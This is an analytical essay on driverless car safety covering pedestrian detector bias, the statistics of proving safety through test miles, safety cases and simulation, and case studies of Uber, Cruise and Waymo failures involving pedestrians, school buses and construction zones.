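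A second explanation is that detectors learn from too few examples of some groups. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) describes vulnerable pedestrians, including children, as under-represented in most training data. Children made up under 3% of the people with age labels in the study by Li and colleagues, and Brandão points out that children are often in school when researchers take the photographs. He adds that they run, play and bend down more than adults, so a detector would need more examples to cover their postures.

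But rarity can explain only part of the difference. In the posture study, the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common. People were easiest to detect from behind, the rarest of the three views. Some shapes are probably easier to tell apart from a post or a tree trunk.

Low light is a third cause, and it raises miss rates for everyone. It can also create a false difference between groups, because a group that appears more often in night images will have a higher overall miss rate even if the detector is equally reliable for everyone under the same conditions. *ICON²* (2023) criticizes earlier tests for lacking a consistent way to separate the effect of a trait such as skin tone from the effect of the scene. Differences in scene probably don't explain the age gap, which appears in separate datasets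 and both by day and by night. They could more easily explain the gap between women and men at night, since the labels don't record clothing or how far each person was from a street lamp.

### Attempts to narrow the gaps

A detector learns by reducing its total error, so a group with 3.5 times as many examples can have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the result. To counter this, Wilson and colleagues tripled the penalty for errors on darker-skinned people during training. Under the strict rule, the score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, and when the researchers repeated the training, the scores for darker-skinned people varied by about as much as they had improved.

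Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the smaller YOLOv12 model further on pedestrian images. With boxes below 0.75 discarded, the gap between standing and walking legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, and the gap for elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3. But the gap between people seen from the side, who may be crossing the road, and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5. A developer who checked only legs and elbows would have missed this increase and concluded that the extra training made the detector fairer.

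Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images and increasing their contrast before the detector processes them. They base this on the better results in daylight, but that is weak support because brightening a photograph can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. Adding more children to the training images is the more direct remedy. Brandão warns that privacy concerns, and in some countries rules against photographing children, make this harder.

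Newer detectors may narrow the gap in detection between children and adults without any work aimed at it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which concerns cameras that look for working children, reports that the recent YOLO26 generation improved mainly on small objects and crowded scenes. It also cites recent studies confirming that children remain harder to detect than adults. If size causes most of the age gap, YOLO26 should narrow it, but only a test on images with labelled children can show whether it does.

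Improving the detector would also not change how the car responds to the people it detects. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) concerns experimental systems in which a language model drives the car. Such a system could detect two pedestrians equally well and still yield to one of them less often.

### Groups guessed from photographs

Annotators in these studies judged pedestrians' ages from appearance, so a tall 13-year-old may count as an adult and a short adult as a child. The studies also define children differently. Brandão defines them as people who haven't reached puberty, while the 2022 dataset of vulnerable pedestrians includes everyone up to 16. Random mistakes in judging age mix the two groups and make the measured gap smaller than the real one, so they are no reason to doubt that a gap exists.

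Li and colleagues report high agreement between their annotators, with scores from 0.80 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But two people looking at the same blurred figure can make the same mistake. Skin tone is even harder to label because it looks different under a street lamp and in the sun. When Wilson and colleagues labelled a sample themselves, even the same annotator gave different answers for the same person on different occasions. They attributed this to the small size of many of the images and restricted the study to boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, roughly 70 pixels wide and 143 tall. Even then, at least two of three annotators agreed on a lighter or darker label for only 71% of the people in the larger set.

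Annotators can assign a group only to people who appear large and clear enough in the image, and these people are also the easiest for a detector to find. The tests therefore leave out many of the people detectors are most likely to miss, such as someone far away on an unlit road. Nobody can tell from the photographs whether the gaps between groups are larger or smaller among the people left out.

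## The view that rare failures cannot be found by driving test miles

Tests of detectors on photographs can only compare groups that someone has labeled. Safety engineers worry more about weaknesses nobody has anticipated. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes one in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or construction zones, where people wear yellow raincoats and work jackets. The flaw put road workers at particular risk, but a comparison by age, sex or skin tone would have missed it.

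Engineers call such situations edge cases. Some are exotic, like the disco ball that the head of May Mobility, a driverless-vehicle company, gives as an example in Tech Brew (2026). But Koopman uses the term for anything under-represented in the training data, including new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car may have seen thousands of people, poles and stop signs in training and still confuse the two situations.

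Under this definition, every mistake by a car in working order is an edge case, so the claim that edge cases never run out is partly true by definition. The more useful question is whether edge cases are too numerous and too rare for developers to find by driving.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a particular value of *p* would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, we can reject that value with 95% confidence. The highest value we can't reject is the one for which

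(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is tiny. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For example, after 3 million miles without an injury, we can be 95% confident that the car injures someone no more than once per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

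That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some crashes occur:

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

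Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year, so 11 billion miles would take it more than 50 years. Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. A fleet with a true death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have roughly an 87% chance of showing that it was safer than them within 580 million miles. Waymo could reach that total around the end of 2027 at its current pace.

### Why 271 million miles do not settle it

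Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles almost exactly match the distance in the RAND study. But Waymo's record isn't free of deaths. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old died, according to the website Humanoid Liability. A motorcyclist also died after running into the back of a Waymo. (The death in Dallas in August came after the June count.)

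With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, which gives an upper limit of 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The best single estimate is 0.7. The human rate in the IIHS study was about 2, so Waymo's cars may well be much safer, but we can't yet rule out that they are slightly worse. If we left out a crash because the Waymo was standing still, we would also have to remove blameless human drivers from the benchmark.

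The benchmark has also fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. A developer would have needed 217 million miles without a death to show that its cars matched the 2021 rate, and 272 million for the 2025 rate. A national average is a poor standard for a service that operates in a few cities, because state rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Those rates correspond to 637 million and 188 million miles.

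The cars also keep changing. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the RAND calculation assumes the system and its use stay the same. Waymo's total combines many software releases. A release used for two months covers about 33 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the rule of three would show only that the release's death rate was below 9 per 100 million miles, a limit about eight times the national rate. Waymo replies that recent releases account for most of its miles and that dividing the data further would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, but the total still describes an average of past versions rather than the current software.

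The same difficulty arises in new cities, although the evidence there is more encouraging. In Atlanta, Waymo had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, compared with the 56 it expected from human drivers, so its advantage in common crashes evidently carried over. It had no crashes there with serious injuries or deaths, but it expected only about two from human drivers, and at that rate there would be none about 15% of the time.

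### Many kinds of failure, each very rare

Even if a developer could drive billions of test miles, it might not find most of the ways its cars can fail. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explains why by comparing two imaginary cars. Each car has one dangerous surprise per million miles, and each developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem it sees.

| | Car A | Car B |
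|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds found and fixed | Practically all | About 1,000 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Hardly any surprises remain | 1.01 million |

Car A's developer sees each problem about ten times and can fix them all. Car B's developer does just as much work, but about 99,000 kinds of surprise remain and the car is only 1% safer. Halving car B's failure rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing, more than 300 years at Waymo's current pace. Statisticians say car B's failures have a heavy tail, meaning that the very rare kinds together make up much of the risk.

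The example assumes that every fix works. Koopman has since argued that retraining sometimes fails to correct a mistake, perhaps because developers now train single large networks to do most of the driving. Because new situations also keep appearing as the world changes, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a car must be able to detect when it meets something unfamiliar. Remote assistance also depends on this ability, and Koopman warns that a power cut could make many cars request help at the same time.

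Nobody outside the companies knows whether real driverless cars are more like car A or car B. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A developer could find out from its own logs using Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past failures that are the only one of their kind so far. That share would be 99% for car B and close to zero for car A. The answer would depend somewhat on how finely the developer sorted its failures into kinds.

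A car with a heavy tail of surprises can still be safer than a human driver. If one in ten of car B's surprises injured someone, it would have 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, far below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. So Koopman and the people who find Waymo's record persuasive can both be right.

But the heavy tail could be serious for small groups of people. Suppose a fleet meets a rider on a hand-pedalled tricycle once every 10 million miles and hits one in ten of these riders. The fleet would average one such collision per 100 million miles, so its developer might never see one in testing, even though each rider would face a 10% chance of being hit at every encounter.

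### Building a safety case

Koopman and other safety engineers want developers to write a safety case before deploying a car and to keep checking it afterwards. Koopman (2023) adds that developers should leave an extra margin for unknowns.

The main standard for safety cases is UL 4600, first published in 2020. It grew partly out of work at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre, according to *ICSE keynote* (2022). The standard lists topics that the safety case must address, and the developer must support each claim with evidence and have someone independent assess the result. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

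For example, a developer might claim that its car can safely pass a school at drop-off time. The developer would start with a hazard analysis, asking what could go wrong at each step. A parked car might hide a child, the detector might respond too late, or the map might lack the school's hours. It would then choose a remedy for each hazard, such as driving more slowly beside queued cars, and test it in simulation and with child-sized dummies.

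The argument would still rest on assumptions, such as that a child first comes into view less than 20 feet ahead in no more than one in 10,000 passes. Developers following UL 4600 would monitor such assumptions after deployment with safety performance indicators. If the cars' logs showed ten such appearances in the first 10,000 passes, the developer would know that its argument was wrong before any child was hurt, even if it didn't know why. By the rule of three, 30,000 passes without a close appearance would support the assumption. A large fleet could record that many passes in weeks, whereas collecting evidence about deaths takes years.

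Safety cases also have weaknesses. A hazard analysis can include only the hazards that analysts think of, and an indicator can reveal only problems that affect something the car measures. For example, an indicator may not count a child whom the detector misses altogether. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) also criticize industry standards for focusing on specifically identified hazards and carrying over assumptions from vehicles that humans supervise.

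Safety engineers also have to decide whose safety the argument should cover. Koopman (2024) asks whether it is acceptable for a technology to reduce total harm while shifting risk onto vulnerable people. He notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents listed by San Francisco's fire department (15%) happened in the Tenderloin, a poor district. We can't tell whether that is disproportionate without knowing what share of the cars' driving was there. A safety case could include a separate claim about each such place or group.

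Waymo says it already has a safety case and checks every new software release against acceptance criteria before deployment. This is a good answer to the complaint that its crash record describes old software, because a process that has repeatedly approved safe releases is more likely to approve another safe one. The process is less reassuring when the company starts driving in new conditions, as its failed fix for freeway construction zones showed.

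### What simulation can and cannot find

Developers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of a car following another that brakes abruptly. If the car in front brakes hard in one of every 10,000 drives, and the car behind then hits it 1% of the time, a million randomly chosen simulations would produce about one crash. Simulating hard braking 10,000 times would produce about 100 crashes. Multiplying that 1% crash rate by the one-in-10,000 chance of hard braking gives the same estimate of one crash per million drives, with much less uncertainty and a hundredth of the simulations.

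This works well for hazards that the developer knows about, if the simulator is accurate and the developer knows how often the hazard occurs. An automated search can also try combinations that no engineer has listed, such as a stop sign, a pole and a road worker in an unusual arrangement. EVMagz reports that the truck developer Kodiak has built an AI tool, BreakPoint, to search for hidden failures. Koopman's objection that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" is therefore a little too strong. But a search can't find a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as the way a wet yellow raincoat reflects red light. Koopman expects AI-generated training data to help with combinations but not to solve the whole problem.

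Another approach is to simulate real crashes with the driverless car in place of one of the human drivers. Waymo did this for fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause, and Waymo didn't need hundreds of millions of miles to get it. But because the sample contains only crashes that humans had, it can't include new kinds that driverless cars might cause, such as the one near the Golden Gate Bridge after a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane.

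The result also depends on where a simulation starts. After the collision in Santa Monica, Waymo said that a human driver would probably have hit the girl at a higher speed. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model of an attentive driver covers only what happens once the danger is visible. A careful person might have slowed down earlier because children were arriving at school. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo was cautious enough.

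Road driving is still the best way to encounter things that no simulator contains. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that testing, mostly in the real world, is the key to reducing hidden software errors. Koopman's arithmetic shows that driving alone is not enough, which is consistent with that argument.

### The cost of waiting

The strictest response to unknown failures would be to keep driverless cars off the road until developers had found nearly all the failures. Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written the 2016 study, and David Groves estimated how such a delay might affect road deaths in the 2017 RAND modelling study that Waymo cites. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands”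 of lives*, allowing them at 10% saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions the study explored, and in the short term under nearly all of them. The savings could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

Those totals depend on the cars becoming common and much safer. If cars that were 10% safer had done a tenth of US driving in 2025, they would have prevented only about 370 of that year's 36,640 road deaths.

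The argument also assumes that we know the cars are 10% safer. By the formula in the 2016 study, a developer would need about 51 billion miles to show a 10% lower death rate. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes makes it reasonable to think that its cars are that much safer on the city streets it knows well. Outsiders can't check this for an operator that doesn't publish its mileage.

Regulators can also respond to a known failure by restricting part of a service, which keeps the benefits of the rest. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" but barred them only from freeways.

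## Whether the failures seen on the road could have been found beforehand

California barred Waymo from freeways only after its cars had driven into construction closures. It would be better to find such failures before road workers or passengers encounter them. In a few cases, investigators or the company later worked out what went wrong, and we can use these cases to judge whether developers could have found the failures beforehand.

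Almost any test looks obvious in hindsight, so we need a standard that doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. We count a test as reasonable only if it covers a situation that a developer could have listed from traffic law, a driver's handbook or ordinary crash statistics. The developer must also have been able to run the test at the time, on a track, in simulation or on recorded sensor data.

### Tempe, 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle

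On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself but had a safety driver on board, and its software was far less mature than that of today's driverless taxis.

Uber's self-driving car had plenty of time to stop before it hit Elaine Herzberg. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that the system detected her six seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 43 mph, so it was then 378 feet away from her, and a car at that speed can stop within about 90 feet once it brakes.

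The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, explains how the system lost those seconds. The software classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. It predicted either that she was standing still or that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. The same loss of tracking history could also affect a woman pushing a wheelchair.

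The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It registered an emergency just over a second before the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. The company relied on the safety driver to intervene, but the driver was looking down.

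A reasonable test would have caught this failure. Most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen away from junctions, so any set of tests should include people who cross mid-block. Uber could have pulled a dummy and a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of test track at night. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version of the software, which began to brake more than four seconds before the time of the impact, so the sensors had supplied enough information and the original design had failed to use it.

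### San Francisco, 2023, and Dallas, 2026: people thrown by another car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. But the engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. One camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person, so it didn't detect that the car had run her over and that she was still underneath.

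Cruise estimated in its recall that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is more miles than its driverless cars had driven, so test driving would probably not have found the problem. This seems to support Koopman's view that developers can't find rare failures by accumulating miles.

But only the first half of the event was rare, because any collision with a pedestrian can leave the person under the car. A human driver who has hit someone is expected to look before moving the car. Cruise could have laid a dummy against the wheels of a stopped car and checked whether the car moved. An engineer analysing the pull-over manoeuvre could have thought of this test by asking what might be in the way, without imagining the other driver.

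The crash that led to a death in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began in a similar way. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* gives the police account. A man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk late at night when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo going the other way. Both vehicles stopped. The man died in hospital.

*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports more details from Waymo. The empty car was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet ahead, and it began to slow in case he entered its lane. An SUV then hit the man and threw him about 30 feet. The Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph by the time he struck its left rear side.

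Police said that nobody was at fault. These facts come from the police and Waymo, not from a federal investigation. They include no known failure of the automated driving system, so the case can't help us judge whether testing would have found one. According to these accounts, the car stopped and stayed stopped, as Cruise's car should have done.

### School buses and the August 2025 update

In every US state, drivers in both directions on a two-lane road without a median must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, as Blad explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The bus signals these stops with flashing red lights and a stop arm extended from its side. The rule protects children who step out from in front of the bus, where an approaching driver may not see them in time.

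Meeting a school bus is an ordinary situation for a driverless car. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company's cars safely handled thousands of such encounters every week. But during that school year, its cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the combination of an old feature and a new prediction method. The cars already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. The software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The old feature hadn't caused this before, and the new prediction method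 may have been better in most other situations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly. |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it, the first known case. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule. |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars. |
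| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district has documented. |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives a wrong answer. |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. |

The people at risk were schoolchildren, some of them very close to the cars. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car "was still in the road", according to a letter from the Austin district quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. On 19 December, a month after the fix, a Waymo passed a bus as a child was preparing to cross to it, Blad reports. An incident on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route.

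Waymo reported no collisions and points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the risk, but no sensor on the car can reliably detect a child hidden behind a bus, which is why the law requires drivers to wait even when they see nobody.

Waymo could probably have caught the fault before September by running the new release on recordings of encounters with buses. The company links 12 police citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, recordings of as many bus encounters as its fleet has in two weeks would have produced about three failures. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, the chance of seeing at least one would have been more than 95%. The real chance was probably higher, because police don't cite every violation. This assumes that the recordings would reproduce the error, which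 is plausible for a bus that is standing still.

A less careful test might have missed the fault for two reasons. Schools are closed for much of the summer, so cars testing the release on the road before 20 August would have met few buses picking up children. The cars also usually slowed or stopped at first, so a simulation that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a success. To catch the fault, a test has to continue until the bus pulls in its stop arm.

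Software engineers call this kind of fault a regression, meaning that an update breaks something that used to work. They guard against regressions by repeating old tests on every new version. Waymo evidently missed this one when it checked the August release.

Waymo's cars were already passing school buses before the August release. Waymo writes that its engineers were analysing "increased rates" of this behaviour, which implies a lower rate before. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025, three months before the release. School buses were therefore a known weak point when Waymo deployed the release.

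### Violations after the fix

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin district's complaint that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about its software updates. Waymo only began installing the fix that day and finished on 17 November, so some or all of those five cars may still have had the old software, and their violations don't establish that the fix failed.

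Later violations are much stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 in Austin by mid-January. The December recall could not have helped, because it formally recorded the November fix and added no new software.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined and said its updated cars were better than human drivers in these situations. Keeping the cars off school bus routes for a few hours a day would have narrowed their operational design domain while Waymo checked whether the fix worked. It would also have left some people without a ride, or in a car with a human driver.

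NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is confidential and that opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

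The fix could have reduced the number of incidents per week even if most incidents happened after it. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and 17 November, and most of the school year was still to come. If there had been 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 25 in the remaining 25 weeks of school, most would have happened after the fix even though the weekly number had fallen by 60%.

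Waymo told reporters in its defence that it had received no citations since March, which makes such a large fall less likely. If the incidents also stopped around then, the later ones happened over roughly 12 to 16 weeks of school. For them to outnumber those from the first eight weeks, the weekly number can't have fallen by more than about half. Incidents may have continued without citations, and NHTSA could settle this by publishing the incident dates.

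### The wrong answer from Michigan

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

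The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

Here the software requested help at the right moment, but the remote agent wrongly answered "No". The NTSB has not explained why. The agent might have been inattentive, had a poor view of the bus, or seen video that didn't show the flashing lights clearly. Remote assistance can also fail because overconfident software never requests it.

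Developers can test remote agents as well as software. They could show agents recorded clips of buses with and without active signals, over the same video link and under the same time pressure as on the road, and count the wrong answers. By the rule of three, 300 clips without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that agents are wrong no more than 1% of the time. An error rate of 1% may still be too high, because a fleet that met 2,000 buses a week and requested help with a tenth of them would get two wrong answers a week.

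Asking a second agent would help if the first was inattentive, but it would help less if the video was misleading, because both agents would see the same thing. When the car's own sensors have detected a stop arm, it is safer for the car to stay stopped until the bus pulls the arm in, whatever the agent answers. But a car that has mistaken something else for a stop arm might then block the road for a long time, so the developer would have to test for that too.

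### Human drivers at the same buses

The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Humans drove the other five, and four of those passed while the Waymo was waiting. Blad cites a survey-based estimate from the state officials who oversee school transport that drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year nationwide.

Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers is therefore plausible, and a rough calculation supports it. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 42 million illegal passes is nearly 13 per million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, according to Transport Topics. At the human rate, it would have committed around 440 violations between mid-September and mid-January. The Austin and Atlanta districts together documented 33, some from before September.

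Those 33 are surely an undercount, because they come from only two districts and depend on what bus cameras recorded. But Waymo could have had ten times as many and still been below the human figure. The bigger weakness is that the comparison doesn't account for how often each group of drivers meets a school bus. Robotaxis drive a lot in the evening and at night, when there are no school buses, and the human figure covers every kind of road. Waymo could give a much better answer by publishing violations per bus encounter, before and after each release.

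Even if Waymo's cars compared favourably with human drivers, that wouldn't excuse the August fault. Human drivers pass buses for many separate reasons, so no single correction can stop them all, but Waymo's cars acquired the same fault from one release, which the company could have held back. A parent can reasonably think both that the cars are better than most drivers at bus stops and that Waymo should have tested them properly there.

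### Cones on the freeway

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the construction-zone recall that Waymo decided on 8 June 2026. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so no recent update had introduced the flaw.

Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in April, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

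Waymo says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The people most at risk were road workers and the cars' passengers. Waymo changed the software so that the cars recognise these zones better, slow down when they may be in one, and rely more on remote assistance. It had installed the new software on every driverless car by 29 June, before California's freeway ban in November.

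Every driver's handbook covers construction zones, and road agencies plan many closures in advance. Waymo could have sent cars with safety drivers towards closed ramps and rows of cones, varying the layout each time. Such tests would probably have exposed at least the failure in Phoenix, which recurred five times in one day. They might not have exposed every layout that the software handles badly, because the Phoenix and Bay Area cars entered the construction zones in different ways, and a fix for one layout may not work for another.

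### In what sense the failures were unknown

The cases differ in how a developer could have found the problem:

| Case | Kind of failure | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Foreseeable but untested, made worse by a distracted safety driver | Pull a dummy and a bicycle across an unmarked road |
| San Francisco, 2023 | A rare start that few would imagine, then a foreseeable danger | Lay a dummy against the wheels of a stopped car |
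| School buses, autumn 2025 | Introduced by an update | Run the new release on recorded bus encounters |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Caused by the human link | Measure remote agents' errors on recorded clips |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Foreseeable but not tested well enough | Drive towards varied closures with a safety driver |

All of these count as unknown failure modes, but nearly all of them occurred in well-known situations. Uber's engineers knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and Waymo's knew that cars must wait for school buses, but they didn't know how their own software would behave in those situations. A developer can find that out by testing the software in situations it already knows about.

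Most of these failures involved a feature that served a sensible purpose. Uber delayed braking to avoid false alarms, Cruise's car pulled over to clear the lane, and Waymo's cars moved to avoid blocking a bus or to keep away from other freeway hazards. A developer could list every rule that can make the car keep moving and every situation in which it must stop or stay stopped, then simulate each pair. If there were 30 such rules and 100 such situations, the developer would have 3,000 combinations to simulate, few enough to run on every new release. These tests would still miss failures that occur only when three or four things coincide.

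None of this refutes Koopman's argument about rare failures. Federal agencies investigate failures that kill someone or happen repeatedly, and testing should have found the ones that happen often. A very rare failure may cause one odd crash that nobody traces to its source, or a near miss that nobody reports. The documented cases therefore show that developers have missed failures they could have found, but provide very little evidence of how many remain that are too rare to find beforehand.

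NHTSA's school bus inquiry may provide better evidence, because it is meant to determine what caused the later incidents. If most of them shared one or two causes, Waymo could have found those causes with ordinary tests. If there were nearly as many causes as incidents, even a situation as familiar as a stopped school bus would have a heavy tail of rare failures.

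## Whether missed detections in tests lead to more children being hit

Investigators did not find in any of these cases that a car hit a child because its detector had missed the child. Such a crash is still a concern because, in tests on photographs, research detectors miss children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Researchers and Waymo disagree about whether driverless taxis have the same gap.

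Jie Zhang co-wrote *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), the revised version of the test by Li and colleagues. Zhang argues in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems that the researchers tested, so "we can be quite sure that they are running into the same issues". A Waymo spokesperson replies in the same article that the company's cars also use lidar and radar, which pick up details that are hard to capture with cameras alone.

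Zhang can't check the claim because the companies don't publish their detectors. Children are small and rare in street images, which would make them harder for any camera-based detector to find, so the companies' detectors probably have a gap too. But a company can train on far more images than a university team, so its gap could be much smaller. Missing a child in one image also doesn't have to lead to a collision, because the car has other sensors, takes many images a second, and can brake for things it hasn't recognised.

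### What lidar and radar add

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared camera-based research detectors with lidar-based ones. The lidar detectors found more pedestrians and were less affected by distance. Lidar may therefore help if camera software misses children because they are small. But the lidar detectors did better on moving pedestrians than on standing ones, so they may help a child who is already crossing more than one who is waiting at the kerb.

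Combining lidar with cameras can detect pedestrians better than lidar alone. *Improving 3D Object Detection for Pedestrians with Virtual Multi-View Synthesis Orientation Estimation* (2019) counted a pedestrian as found if the detector placed the person's centre within 30 centimetres of its true position. Among pedestrians who were moderately difficult to detect, a lidar-only detector missed 20% and a detector that combined lidar with camera images missed 6%. The two detectors also differ in design, so the added camera images may not explain the whole improvement.

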